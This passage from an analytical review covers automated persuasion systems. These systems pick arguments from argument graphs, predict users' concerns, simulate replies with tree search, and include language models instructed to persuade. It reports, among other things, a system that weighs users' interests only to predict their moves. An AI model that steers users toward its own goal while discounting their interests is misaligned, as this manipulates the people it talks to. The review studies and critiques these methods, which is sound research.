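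The researchers used these answers to train a decision tree for each pair of concerns. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their conscientiousness score is above a certain level, until they reach an endpoint called a leaf. Each leaf holds the proportion of its members who ranked one concern above the other. The tree comparing the economy with fairness, for example, sorts people by conscientiousness and neuroticism. A new user takes the personality test and answers the background questions before the dialogue, and the system looks up the proportions for people with similar answers. The user therefore has to reveal personal information instead of ranking the concerns.

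With 110 people, these proportions are rough. If a tree has four leaves of equal size, each contains about 27 people, and a proportion near one half has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. More questions would describe the user more precisely but leave fewer people in each leaf. The researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a tree on people left out of its training, to choose each tree's depth and the minimum number of people per leaf.

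In the cycling study, 49 people compared concerns in pairs, and could also call two concerns equal or impossible to compare. On a measure that Hadoux and Hunter designed for these four possible answers, the trees' predictions had an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.37 for random guesses that followed the overall frequencies of the answers. For 17 of the 22 pairs that they needed, Hadoux and Hunter ended up with a single prediction for everybody, so personality cannot explain why those predictions do better than random guessing. They nevertheless conclude that personality and demographic information is useful.

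The same participants also chose the counterargument they found most persuasive against each of six arguments. Their choices mostly matched their stated preferences, since the concerns behind the counterarguments they chose usually ranked at least as high as the concerns behind those they rejected. This supports using stated preferences, though not predicting them from personality.

### The preference score and the concern score

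To compare possible dialogues, the system needs a number for how well its arguments match the user's concerns. It starts from the preference score of two concerns:

pref(*m*, *c*) = the proportion of people who rank *m* at least as high as *c*

If nobody ranks two concerns equally, pref(*m*, *c*) and pref(*c*, *m*) add up to 1.

The system then scores each of its own moves after the opening claim. Let *K* be the set of concerns in the arguments it plays. Let *M* be the set of missed concerns, which appear in other possible replies to the same objections but not in the arguments played. The penalty for the move is the average preference for the missed concerns over the chosen ones:

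penalty = Σ pref(*m*, *c*) / (|*K*| × |*M*|), summed over every *c* in *K* and every *m* in *M*

If the system has missed no concerns, the penalty is 0. The dialogue's concern score is the average of 1 − penalty over all these moves, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user objects that fees leave students in debt, and the graph contains three replies. One is about student finances, one about education and one about employment. Suppose also that 60% of people rank education above student finances, 30% rank employment above student finances, and 20% rank employment above education. The system can then score its options as follows:

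| Concerns in the system's reply | Penalty | 1 − penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Student finances | (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Education | (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Employment | (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Student finances and education | (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0 | 1.00 |

If the system can give only one of these replies, it should choose the one about education, which scores 0.7. Suppose it later answers another objection with an argument about fairness when the only alternative was about government finances. If 10% of people rank government finances above fairness, this second move scores 0.9. The concern score of the whole dialogue is the average of the two, (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8.

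Hadoux and colleagues want the score to favour arguments that address a few important concerns over arguments that touch on many less important ones. The last two rows of the table show that it does not always do this. Adding the reply about student finances raises the score above that of the best single reply, and giving all three replies scores 1 because together they cover every concern. A single argument tagged with all three concerns would also score 1, even though one of them matters little to most people.

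The paper's worked example contains a mistake. A quarter of people in the example prefer a concern *C*₂ to a concern *C*₃, but the last step also uses a quarter for the proportion who prefer *C*₃ to *C*₂. With strict rankings, this second proportion must be three quarters. Correcting it lowers the dialogue's concern score from 0.75 to 0.5.

The system calculates a dialogue's reward by multiplying the concern score by the predicted final belief in the persuasion goal, so a dialogue needs to score well on both.

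### When the system and the user want different outcomes

The concern score treats what the user cares about as a means of achieving the system's goal. In *Machine Learning for Utility Prediction in Argument-Based Computational Persuasion*, Donadello, Hunter and colleagues (2021) instead represent the user's interests separately. They use bi-party decision theory, which gives every possible ending of a dialogue two utilities, numbers that express how good that ending is for the system and for the user.

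In their example, a system wants a user to eat less red meat. The user has two possible answers to the system's opening argument, and after each answer the system can choose between two closing arguments. This gives four endings:

| User's answer | System's closing argument | Utility for the system | Utility for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a* | 2 | 2 |
| First | *b* | 3 | 6 |
| Second | White meat | 4 | 7 |
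| Second | Fish | 6 | 4 |

The method works backwards from the dialogue's possible endings, assuming that each party chooses whatever leads to the highest utility for itself. After the first answer, the system would choose *b*, which is worth 3 to the system and 6 to the user. After the second answer, it would argue for fish, which is worth only 4 to the user. The user therefore gives the first answer.

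Donadello and colleagues describe such a policy as a good compromise between the two utilities. Yet white meat would have been better for both, with a utility of 4 for the system and 7 for the user. They cannot reach that outcome because the system would argue for fish as soon as it could, and the user expects this. A real user probably would not look so far ahead. One who gave the second answer hoping to hear about white meat would be offered fish. The system considers the user's interests to predict the user's moves, but gives them no weight in its own choices.

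Domain experts can set the system's utilities from evidence about diet and health, but the user's utilities have to come from the user. Asking about every ending would take too long, so Donadello and colleagues train programs on the utilities of earlier users and ask each new user only a few questions. They compare two methods. One asks about a fixed set of endings and predicts the rest by support vector regression, a standard technique for predicting numbers. The other sorts earlier users into groups with similar utilities and learns which questions best reveal a new user's group. For example, a user who gives high utilities to both white meat and fish belongs to a group that likes animal protein. The system keeps the user's own answers and uses the group's average utilities for the remaining endings.

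Donadello and colleagues tested both methods on simulated users, with ten random dialogue trees and ten sets of 2,000 users for each tree. For every test user, they compared the ending the system reached using the predicted utilities with the one it would have reached using the true utilities, and added up the differences for the two parties. With answers about 10% of the endings, the regression method's total difference averaged 2.8, or 1.4 per party, on a scale from 1 to 11. It needed answers about half of the endings to do as well as the grouping method did with 10%.

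The grouping method had an advantage in this test because the researchers had generated the users in groups. They also tried a more realistic tree about red meat, with 23 endings and arguments from the literature on diet and behaviour change. Demographic information alone reduced the average difference to about 1.7 for the grouping method and 2.1 for regression. But the researchers created the 2,000 users for this test by copying six invented profiles, such as a young student or a career woman, and adding random noise. Each profile had its own demographic details and utilities, so demographics predicted utilities by design. The results show that the methods can recover groups where these exist, but not that real people's preferences fall into such groups.

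### Trials with people

Three studies tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it selects arguments by concern alone, without modelling beliefs.

Hadoux and Hunter recruited 100 British workers who commuted by some means other than walking or cycling, and lost one person's data. A chatbot tried to persuade them to cycle to work. For 50 people, it chose the reply whose concerns the decision trees predicted they would prefer, and for the other 49 it chose at random among the available replies. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −5 to 5 before and after the dialogue. The average rating rose by 0.33 with the concern-based chatbot and fell by 0.06 with the random one. Most people in both groups did not change their opinion, and most had already agreed that they should cycle to work.

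Hadoux and Hunter report that the difference between the groups was statistically significant, with a *p*-value below 0.035. However, they treated the concern-based group's results as exact expected values and tested whether the control group departed from them, which ignores chance variation in the concern-based group. An ordinary comparison of the two groups, using counts reconstructed from the published percentages, gives a *p*-value of about 0.27, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

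In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hunter and colleagues (2019) identified users' concerns more simply, by having a chatbot ask about them. The chatbot was meant to persuade meat eaters to consider eating less meat. It first asked whether they were more concerned about their health or about the environment and animals. It then presented 12 arguments, and the user agreed or disagreed with each. The concern-based version used only arguments about the chosen concern. The control version used six arguments about each concern, so half of its arguments also addressed the one the user had chosen.

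Each version had two variants, with 50 participants for every combination. When a user agreed with an argument, one variant moved on and the other asked, "Why do you eat meat then?", which annoyed many people. Participants stated their intention on a five-point scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would" consider eating less meat. The concern-based chatbot raised intentions by an average of 0.64 points without the question and 0.44 with it, compared with 0.20 and 0.10 for the control.

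Users disagreed with about as many arguments in the concern-based version as in the control, an average of 3.5 of the 12 without the annoying question and 4 with it. They accepted arguments about the other concern about as readily as arguments about their own, but those arguments changed their intentions less. This is the best evidence in the three studies that concerns matter separately from beliefs, although it relies on intentions that people reported immediately after the chat.

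In an earlier part of the study, the researchers showed 100 meat eaters several types of counterargument and asked which ones appealed to them. Participants selected only 6% of the direct rebuttals of their own reason for eating meat, 33% of the suggestions, such as having one meat-free day a week, and about half of the arguments about good or bad consequences. Systems that rely on argument graphs may therefore leave out the arguments that people find most appealing, because an attack in a graph is most naturally a direct rebuttal. Chalaguine and colleagues used only arguments about consequences in their chatbot.

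In *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, Chalaguine and Hunter (2020) let users type objections to tuition fees in their own words. The chatbot searched a crowdsourced collection of 1,288 arguments for the one with the most similar wording. A classifier also assigned the objection to one of five concerns: student finance, government finance, employment, free education or fairness. The researchers had defined each concern by keywords, such as "loan" and "debt" for student finance. The concern-based chatbot replied with a counterargument about the same concern, whereas the control picked a counterargument at random. If the concern-based chatbot found no suitable reply, or the control found no match, it used one of seven general arguments for keeping the fees.

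With the concern-based chatbot, 23 of 50 people moved towards the goal of keeping the fees, compared with 4 of 50 in the control group. This difference is surprisingly large, because seven of the chatbot's 12 arguments in an average chat were the general ones. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers trained the classifier partly on what users typed to the control chatbot, so the control group must have taken part earlier.

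It is also unclear whether addressing users' concerns caused the effect. The chatbot kept to the subject of the user's latest objection, answering a point about debt with an argument about debt, as any relevant reply would. It did not estimate what mattered most to the user. In the concern-based group, 31 people said the arguments were relevant, compared with 21 in the control group. Chalaguine and Hunter may therefore have measured the benefit of relevance more than the benefit of knowing the user.

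The table compares the percentages of people who changed their views or intentions in each trial.

| Trial | How the system identified the concern | Moved towards the goal: concern-based / control | Moved away: concern-based / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoux and Hunter, cycling | Predicted from personality and demographics | 26% / 22% | 12% / 24% |
| Chalaguine and colleagues, meat, without the extra question | Asked the user | 56% / 24% | 0% / 6% |
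| Chalaguine and colleagues, meat, with the extra question | Asked the user | 44% / 16% | 0% / 14% |
| Chalaguine and Hunter, tuition fees | Classified the user's typed objection | 46% / 8% | 2% / 10% |

The gains were largest where the system took the concern from the user's own words or choices, but the trials differ in too many other ways to show that prediction was the weak point in the cycling study. An ordinary comparison of the two groups does support the meat study's result, with *p*-values of about 0.001 and 0.002 for the two variants.

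### Averages and individuals

The cycling chatbot may not have adapted much to individuals. Most of its trees gave everyone the same answer, so it usually chose the reply with the more popular concern, while the control group received random replies. Testing whether personal predictions help would require a third group that always received the reply with the more popular concern.

A preference score of 0.6 means that the concern is the wrong choice for up to 40% of people. The concern score is an average of preference scores, so when the system uses proportions, it calculates the average score that a move would get from all the people in a leaf. It then picks the best single move for the group, which can still be bad for a large minority. In the meat study, 110 of the 200 participants were more concerned about their health and 90 about the environment and animals. A chatbot that followed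 the majority would have talked to everyone about health, which was the wrong concern for 45% of them.

Some people may not have a stable ranking. When Hadoux and Hunter let participants compare concerns in pairs, they could identify the most important concern or concerns for only 22 of the 49 participants. The other 27 either gave circular preferences, such as health over safety, safety over comfort and comfort over health, or called too many concerns equal or incomparable. Hadoux and Hunter suggest that these people may have made mistakes or judged different pairs by different criteria. In the tuition-fee study, participants had to put all the concerns in a single order, so even people without a stable ranking had to give one. The decision trees then learned from all the rankings as if they were equally firm.

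Asking users directly about their preferences avoids prediction errors. The meat chatbot had only two concerns to compare, so it took one question. Comparing every pair of the 11 tuition-fee concerns would take 55. But the system can choose its next reply without the whole ranking. If the available replies differ only in whether they address student finances or education, it could ask about just those two concerns.

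## Simulating replies to choose a counterargument

A system that estimates a user's beliefs and concerns well can still choose the wrong counterargument if it considers only the immediate effect. Suppose it can reply with X or Y, and each finished dialogue gets a reward from 0 to 1. If the user raises no further objection, the reward is 0.8 for X and 0.6 for Y, so a system that looks no further would choose X. But half of users will object to X in a way the system cannot answer well, and the reward is then only 0.2. Although 80% will object to Y, the system has a good answer for them, and the reward is then 0.65. The average reward is therefore 0.5 for X and 0.64 for Y.

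| Reply | User objects | User stays silent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 (chance 0.5) | 0.8 (chance 0.5) | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.65 (chance 0.8) | 0.6 (chance 0.2) | 0.64 |

The average for X is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, and for Y it is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.64. The system should therefore give Y, even though more users will dispute it. This choice depends on predicting the user correctly. If more than about 73% of users stayed silent after X, X would be the better choice.

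### Dialogues as decision trees

Hadoux and Hunter (2017), in *Strategic Sequences of Arguments for Persuasion Using Decision Trees*, represent a whole dialogue in this way. Their decision trees are unrelated to the ones that predict a user's concerns from a personality test. At a decision node, the system chooses a move. At a chance node, the user replies, and the system can only estimate how likely each reply is. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is one complete dialogue, and each leaf has a reward. One finds the values of the other nodes by working backwards from the leaves:

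value of a decision node = the highest value among the nodes the system can move to

value of a chance node = Σ (probability of a reply) × (value of the node it leads to), summed over all replies

This approach treats the user's replies as chance events, whereas Donadello and colleagues' bi-party method assumes that users choose replies that serve their own interests.

The system can use decision rules other than averaging. With a cautious rule, it compares the worst outcomes (0.2 for X and 0.6 for Y) and picks Y. With an optimistic rule, it compares the best outcomes (0.8 for X and 0.65 for Y) and picks X. Hadoux and Hunter tested how several well-known rules perform when the user model may be inaccurate.

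Working backwards requires the whole tree, which quickly becomes too large. In the earlier case from the tuition-fee protocol, the system has 22 possible moves, since it can give any one of six replies, any of fifteen pairs, or nothing. If each reply opens a menu of three objections, the user can answer a single reply in nine ways, by ticking one of the seven combinations of objections or one of the two "none apply" options, and can answer a pair in 9 × 9 = 81 ways. One exchange can then go in 6 × 9 + 15 × 81 + 1 = 1,270 ways, and three in a row can go in about two billion. The one-sided dialogues that Hunter studied in 2015 avoid much of this growth because the user never replies.

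### Monte Carlo tree search

Hadoux and colleagues therefore examine only a sample of the possible dialogues, using Monte Carlo tree search. The Go-playing program AlphaGo used the same family of methods. The search starts with the current state of the dialogue as the root and repeats four phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the root, the algorithm chooses a move for the system, a simulator produces a reply from the user, and the algorithm goes down to the node for the resulting state. It repeats this until it reaches a leaf of the part of the tree it has built so far.
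2. Expansion. If the dialogue could continue from this leaf, the algorithm adds a node for each possible next state.
3. Simulation. The algorithm plays out the rest of the dialogue to an end, without adding these later steps to the tree.
4. Backpropagation. It calculates the reward of the finished dialogue and uses it to update the averages of all the nodes it passed through on the way down.

In the selection phase, the algorithm has to divide its attention between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. It does this with a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form gives each move *m* the score

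UCB1(*m*) = *r*(*m*) + √(2 ln *N* / *n*(*m*))

Here *r*(*m*) is the average reward of the simulations that used the move, *n*(*m*) is the number of those simulations, and *N* is the total number of simulations that have passed through the node. The algorithm picks the move with the highest score. The second term is larger for moves that have been tried less.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations, 20 with X and 80 with Y, and the averages are 0.50 and 0.64. The score is 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18 for X and 0.64 + 0.34 = 0.98 for Y, so the next simulation uses X even though Y has the higher average. If the averages stay at these values, the search will use Y in about 810 of the first 1,000 simulations and keep checking X in the other 190 or so.

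After the simulations, the system plays the move with the highest average reward. When the real user replies, the node for the new state becomes the root, and the search starts again from there.

Hadoux and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of the system's turns. More simulations would have explored the tree more thoroughly, but users would have had to wait longer and might have lost interest. On average, a user waited between 0.5 and 5 seconds for an answer, depending on how many objections they had ticked.

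A thousand simulations are too few to try each of the 1,270 possible exchanges in the example even once. If the search divides them equally among the 22 moves, each move gets about 45. The reward of X is either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, so it has a standard deviation of 0.3, and an average over 45 simulations has a standard error of about 0.045. The search could therefore easily misrank two moves whose true values differ by only a few hundredths. UCB1 reduces this problem by giving promising moves more simulations, but mostly at the first step. The values of later moves depend largely on the simulation phase. Hadoux and colleagues describe how their system generates the user's replies in that phase, but not how it picks its own later moves. Many programs pick them at random, which undervalues a good opening move that needs a skilful follow-up.

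### Simulating the user's reply

The search needs a simulated user to produce replies. Whenever the system states an argument in a simulated dialogue, the simulator of Hadoux and colleagues generates the user's objections in three steps:

1. Sample. For each objection to the argument, it draws a belief from the beta mixture that describes the surveyed population. If the number is above 0.5, the simulated user believes the objection.
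2. Order. It ranks the believed objections by belief and by how important their concerns are to the user.
3. Filter. It draws a random number *t* between 0 and the number of believed objections, and the simulated user raises the first *t* objections in the ranking.

The score for the second step is

score(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × (number of pairs in which *c* ranks at least as high as *c*′) / |*S*|

where *P*(*B*) is the belief in the objection *B*, *c* is a concern of *B*, and *c*′ is any concern in the set *S* of all concerns that the objections to the same argument address, including those of *B* itself.

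The opening claim about tuition fees has four possible objections. Suppose that each has one concern, and that the simulated user ranks education first, student finances second, fairness third and society fourth. The numbers here are invented:

| Objection | Concern | Belief drawn | Share of concerns ranked no higher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees leave students in debt | Student finances | 0.9 | 3/4 | 0.675 |
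| Fees harm the quality of education | Education | 0.6 | 4/4 | 0.60 |
| Fees are unfair | Fairness | 0.7 | 2/4 | 0.35 |
| University used to be free | Society | 0.4 | not believed | none |

The simulator then draws a number from 0 to 3, and the simulated user raises that many objections: none, only the one about debt, the ones about debt and quality, or all three. If the four numbers are equally likely, each reply has a one in four chance.

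The filter reflects that people do not always voice every objection they have. It also makes a simulated user who believes *n* objections stay silent with probability 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the objections are about. The simulator would produce the chances in the example with X and Y if the user believed one objection to X and four to Y.

In the second step, objections that address several concerns have an advantage because the formula adds up the pairs for all the concerns without dividing by their number. An objection that addressed both student finances and fairness would have a factor of 3/4 + 2/4 = 5/4, which is higher than the factor for an objection that addresses only education, the user's most important concern. The concern score for the system's own arguments is an average over their concerns, so importance is calculated differently for the system's arguments and the simulated user's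 objections.

### The reward

At the end of each simulated dialogue, the system calculates

reward = concern score × final belief in the persuasion goal

In their example, Hadoux and colleagues multiply a concern score of 0.75 by a belief of 0.8 and get a reward of 0.6. With the corrected concern score of 0.5, the reward would be 0.4.

Multiplying the two factors gives them equal weight. An argument scores low if the user believes it but finds it unimportant, or if it addresses the user's main worry but doesn't convince them.

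The system's purpose is only to raise the user's belief in the goal, and multiplying belief by the concern score can work against this. Suppose one dialogue has a predicted final belief of 0.85 and a concern score of 0.7, and another has a belief of 0.7 and a concern score of 0.9. The rewards are 0.595 and 0.63, so the system chooses the second dialogue despite its lower predicted belief. This makes sense only if the belief prediction leaves out some of the persuasive effect of addressing people's concerns. That is plausible, since the update rule does not use concerns, but Hadoux and colleagues had no data from which to estimate how large the correction should be. They acknowledge that it would be desirable to test one system that uses only beliefs and another that uses only concerns.

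Even when the two factors have equal weight, the one that varies more between the available moves has more effect on the choice. In the earlier example of a user who starts with a belief of 0.2 in the goal, the final belief was 0.77 if the user accepted the system's reply and 0.04 if not. The concern scores of the three single replies in the debt example ranged only from 0.25 to 0.70. With numbers like these, predicted belief would decide most choices, although averaging over many simulations makes the differences in belief smaller.

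The reward does not penalize long dialogues, so the system will continue if a third or fourth exchange raises the predicted belief slightly, even though Hadoux and colleagues worry about tiring the user.

### Testing the assumptions

Hadoux and colleagues say the simulator should cover any way a user might actually behave, so that in theory, enough simulations will produce the most robust strategy for real users. But the search maximises an average, which also depends on how often each reply occurs. In the example at the start, X is better than Y if more than 73% of users stay silent after it. The way the simulator draws *t* gives a user with one believed objection a 50% chance of staying silent, but nobody measured how often such users actually do. They may stay silent much less often on a menu, where raising an objection takes one click, than in conversation, which would make X even worse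 than it looks in the simulation.

The simulator also samples a user's belief in each objection independently. Suppose half the population believes that fees leave students in debt, and half believes that fees are unfair. The simulator would give about 25% of simulated users both beliefs and 25% neither, so 75% would have at least one of these objections. But if the same people hold both beliefs, only 50% of real users have at least one objection, and all of them have both. The survey data cannot be used to correct this, because no participant rated two objections from the same menu.

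For the same reason, the user's replies do little to update the system's model of the user. When a user ticks the objection about debt, the search moves to the corresponding part of the tree, but the belief distributions for all the other arguments stay the same. The simulator treats someone who has just raised three objections about money as no more likely than anyone else to believe a fourth. All users get the same belief distributions, and only their predicted preferences over concerns differ. Hadoux and colleagues considered more personal estimates but decided against them because asking about beliefs at every stage could overwhelm users, and modelling subpopulations would increase the waiting time.

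The simulated user can stay silent but cannot reject an argument for a reason that is not on the menu. Real users rejected arguments for unlisted reasons in 19 of the 126 dialogues with the strategic system, by choosing "disagree" at least once. In a simulated dialogue, nothing lowers a user's belief in the system's argument if they have no listed objections, so the predicted reward is too high for users whose reasons the designers did not anticipate.

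Hadoux and colleagues assume that the user's concerns stay the same during the dialogue. They justify this by noting that the dialogues were short and contained no arguments meant to change what users care about. But an argument can change a user's concerns without being meant to. A user who had never thought about government finances may begin to care about them after the system mentions the cost of abolishing fees. If concerns could change, the system would also have to plan which ones to bring up first, a problem Hadoux and colleagues leave for future work. They also did not check that people in the tuition-fee debate choose objections according to the predicted preferences, relying instead on earlier studies about cycling and exercise.

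The protocol allows the system to leave some objections unanswered and concentrate on those that matter most, but the strategic system left objections unanswered in only 3 of its 126 dialogues. A comparison system, which followed the same protocol but chose its replies at random, did so in 23 of 119. Hadoux and colleagues attribute the difference to the comparison system's random choices. The reward probably contributed too, because both of its factors favour answering every objection. Under the update rule, a single believable objection left unanswered keeps the goal at its low value after attack, and the concern score usually rises as the system's replies cover more concerns. The strategic system also seldom had several objections to choose from, since in 88 of its dialogues each side used at most one argument per turn.

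### What other methods assume about the user

Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, instead assume that the persuader has taken part in many earlier dialogues. They use these to estimate which further information an opponent is likely to have, given what the opponent model already contains. For example, if people who raised the debt objection usually went on to say that fees are unfair, the system would expect the same from a new user who raised it. Separate sampling leaves out such connections. The time needed to calculate the likelihoods exactly grows exponentially with the amount of related information, so they estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation. The method works only if new users resemble the earlier ones. It also learns from what people said, which may not include everything they believed.

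*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) describes models of opponents who also plan ahead. The models are nested: the persuader's model of the opponent contains the opponent's model of the persuader, and so on. A nested model can represent a user who withholds an objection because they expect the system to have a good answer, whereas the simulator of Hadoux and colleagues can represent this only as chance. In a second version, the persuader is unsure which opponent model is correct and assigns a probability to each. A third version adds virtual arguments, which the persuader does not know but presumes to exist and to interact with the known ones. These could represent the unlisted reasons of the 19 users who disagreed without ticking an objection. In tests with implemented agents, the added detail improved the agents' performance. But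 nested models depend on people reasoning about what the other side knows and choosing their arguments accordingly, which someone clicking through a menu about tuition fees may not do.

Another approach, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), treats the user's mind as a hidden state that the system infers from the user's behaviour. The system starts with a probability for each possible state and for each reply a user in that state might give. After every reply, it updates the probabilities of the states by Bayes' rule. Suppose two types of user are equally common, and 90% of the first type but only 30% of the second object to a certain argument. If the user objects, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The system accounts for these updates when it plans, so it may choose an argument partly because the user's reply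 will help identify their state. The strategy of Hadoux and colleagues cannot take this benefit into account.

In 2015, Hadoux and other researchers used a variant with mixed observability, in which the system can see part of the state, such as the arguments already made, but not the rest. Daub, Black and Coles note in *An Automated Planning Approach for Generating Argument Dialogue Strategies* that this method assumes probabilistic knowledge of the opponent's strategy. A designer has to know what users might believe and how likely they are to use each argument in each situation.

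Hadoux and colleagues concede that POMDPs are in a sense more powerful than their own tree search. But POMDPs are hard to solve because they have so many hidden states, one for every set of arguments the user might believe. Researchers had demonstrated the exact methods only on examples with ten arguments or fewer. Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning is a compromise that combines tree search with hidden states. It draws one complete hypothetical user at the start of each simulation and keeps that user until the end. After the real user replies, it keeps the hypothetical users who would have given the same reply. A tuition-fee system that used this method would learn from every tick on the menu, but it would need survey data on which beliefs people tend to hold together.

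### Planning for whatever the user may say

*Planning for Persuasion* (Black, Coles and Hampson, 2017) assumes much less about the opponent's behaviour. Its persuader has a list of possible opponents, each with a different set of arguments, and a probability for each opponent. It has no model of how an opponent chooses among those arguments. A strategy is effective against an opponent if it succeeds whatever that opponent says. The planner looks for the strategy that maximises the total probability of the opponents it is effective against.

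They also allow for opponents who learn from what the persuader tells them. One of their examples has six arguments, to which the following wording about tuition fees is an illustrative addition:

- *a*: Fees should stay.
- *b*: Fees leave students in debt. This attacks *a*.
- *c*: Fees are unfair. This also attacks *a*.
- *d*: A degree pays for itself. This attacks *b*.
- *f*: Fees are fair, because graduates on low incomes never repay them in full. This attacks *c*.
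- *e*: If many graduates earn too little to repay the fees, a degree often does not pay for itself. This attacks *d*.

The opponent does not know *e* at first but can infer it from *f*. They know only *b* with probability 0.4, only *c* with probability 0.5, and both with probability 0.1.

| The persuader's strategy | Opponents it is effective against | Probability of guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
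| State *a* and *d* | Knows only *b* | 0.4 |
| State *a*, *d* and *f* together | Knows only *c* | 0.5 |
| State *a* and *d*, and add *f* only if the opponent puts the goal in doubt | Knows only *b*, or only *c* | 0.9 |

The second strategy fails against an opponent who knows only *b*. On hearing *f*, this opponent infers *e*, which defeats *d*, so the objection about debt stands. The third strategy holds *f* back, so an opponent who knows only *b* never hears it. An opponent who knows only *c* can infer *e* but has no objection for *e* to defend. The system of Hadoux and colleagues cannot represent this kind of risk, because it doesn't model the possibility that its own arguments might give the user material for new objections.

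A general strategy specifies what to say after every possible set of earlier arguments. With *n* arguments there are 2^(*n* × 2^(*n*−1)) such strategies, or about 4 billion for four arguments and about 10³⁰⁸ for eight. Black and colleagues therefore search only for simple strategies, which are fixed sequences of moves. The persuader makes the next move in the sequence whenever the goal is not currently acceptable and otherwise says nothing. The researchers translate the search into a standard planning problem that tracks every dialogue each possible opponent could produce. An automated planner first finds any strategy with some chance of guaranteed success, then looks for strategies with a higher chance until none exists.

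On the largest examples, which had 13 arguments, the planner took a little over 200 seconds on average with eight possible opponents. It did not finish within an hour when the persuader had no information and had to consider all 64. The average probability of guaranteed success for these examples was 0.23 to 0.28 for one type of graph and 0.72 to 0.79 for another. In the smaller examples, the probability fell by 0.13 to 0.19 when opponents could infer up to two new arguments from what they heard. These probabilities are lower limits on the chance of success, because a strategy can also succeed against an opponent who has a winning reply but does not use it.

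The guarantee covers only opponents on the list, and it defines success by Dung's semantics, under which the persuader succeeds if the goal belongs to the grounded extension of the arguments exchanged. Black and colleagues say they do not aim to model human persuasion. For a human user, the approach is too cautious because it prepares for the most damaging possible reply, which few users would find. It is also too optimistic, since it counts a user as persuaded once the system has answered their objections. A fixed sequence of arguments also cannot depend on which objection the user raised. In *Generating Policies for Persuasion Dialogues*, Daub builds on simple strategies to produce policies that react to the opponent's moves and update the persuader's estimate of which arguments the opponent has.

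### Learning to predict the next argument

Rosenfeld and Kraus's method, unlike these, starts from observations of how individual people choose their next argument. They had found that Dung's semantics predict these choices poorly, and they trained machine-learning models to predict them. They described each argument by how well other arguments in the graph support it, how close it is to the last argument in the conversation, and whether it supports what the speaker has already said. They also recorded what kinds of argument the speaker had chosen so far and which side the speaker leaned towards.

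In the questionnaire with six short conversations, the model learned from a person's first five choices and predicted the sixth out of four options. It was right for 72% of the American participants and 78% of the Israeli ones. A model trained only on the Americans predicted 76% of the Israelis' choices. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and always predicting the most popular choice was right 41% of the time for the Americans. With only one earlier choice, accuracy for the Americans was 42%, so almost all the improvement over predicting the most popular choice came from observing more of each person's choices. The tuition-fee system does not use this kind of evidence.

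Real conversations offer many more possible arguments. For the telephone calls about capital punishment, Rosenfeld and Kraus built a graph of 30 arguments from five calls, then trained a model on all but one of the remaining calls and tested it on the one left out. The speaker's actual next argument was among the model's top three predictions between 71% and 76% of the time. Their longer article, *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, also reports the 76% figure, from a research programme with more than 1,000 participants.

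Closeness to the last argument was the most useful predictor in the questionnaire and among the most useful in the telephone calls, as people mostly respond to what the other person has just said. But a menu lists only direct attacks on the system's last arguments, so closeness cannot help predict which of them the user will tick. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well such a model would do in the tuition-fee dialogue.

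A further experiment suggests that the predictions may not carry over well to new conversations. Rosenfeld and Kraus had pairs of students chat freely about flu vaccination. After each turn, one student in the pair received three suggested arguments from one of six programs, each used in 17 chats. When the program suggested the three arguments that the model rated most likely, only 26% of the arguments the students then used were among the suggestions. If the model had predicted these chats as well as it predicted the telephone calls, the figure should have been around 70% even if the students had ignored the suggestions. Suggesting the three arguments closest to the last one gave 47%, and combining the top two predictions with the closest remaining argument gave 62%. Suggestions based on Dung's grounded semantics gave 11%, about the same as random ones.

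*Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) identifies a lack of user studies as a crucial gap in work that combines the two fields. Such studies take a lot of work here because the models require conversations about the specific topic. Rosenfeld and Kraus had 33 transcribed calls about capital punishment, and people had to identify the arguments in each by hand. The designer of a system for a new topic usually has no such collection.

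## Language models that anticipate objections

The designer of an argument graph has to collect the arguments and work out which ones attack which for every new topic. A language model can write an argument on a topic that nobody prepared, and users can type their own objections instead of picking from a menu. Some users of the tuition-fee system chose "disagree" for reasons that were not listed, and a language model could have answered those reasons.

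The tuition-fee system stores a number for the user's belief in each argument, but a system built on a language model may have no such record. Some of these systems only instruct the model to persuade. Others also give it an explicit estimate of the user's views, or search through simulated conversations before each reply.

### Models that are only told to persuade

The simplest system gives a language model an instruction to convince the user of a claim, followed by the conversation so far. Anything the model infers about the user is implicit in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text), so a designer cannot look it up or correct it.

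Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tried to recover some of this information. They ran a small model, Llama 3.2, on conversations and trained linear probes on its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. One probe predicted whether the listener had been persuaded, and others predicted the listener's personality and the speaker's strategy. In one conversation between two people about donating to charity, the estimated chance of persuasion fell sharply when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again when they exchanged friendly goodbyes, which the probe misclassified as agreement.

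The model in this experiment only read conversations that others had produced. The results show that its activations contain information about the listener, but not that a model uses this information to choose arguments. It may not need to, since Moore and Cooper (2026) found in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a model can persuade people without planning around what they know and want.

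### Searching through generated conversations

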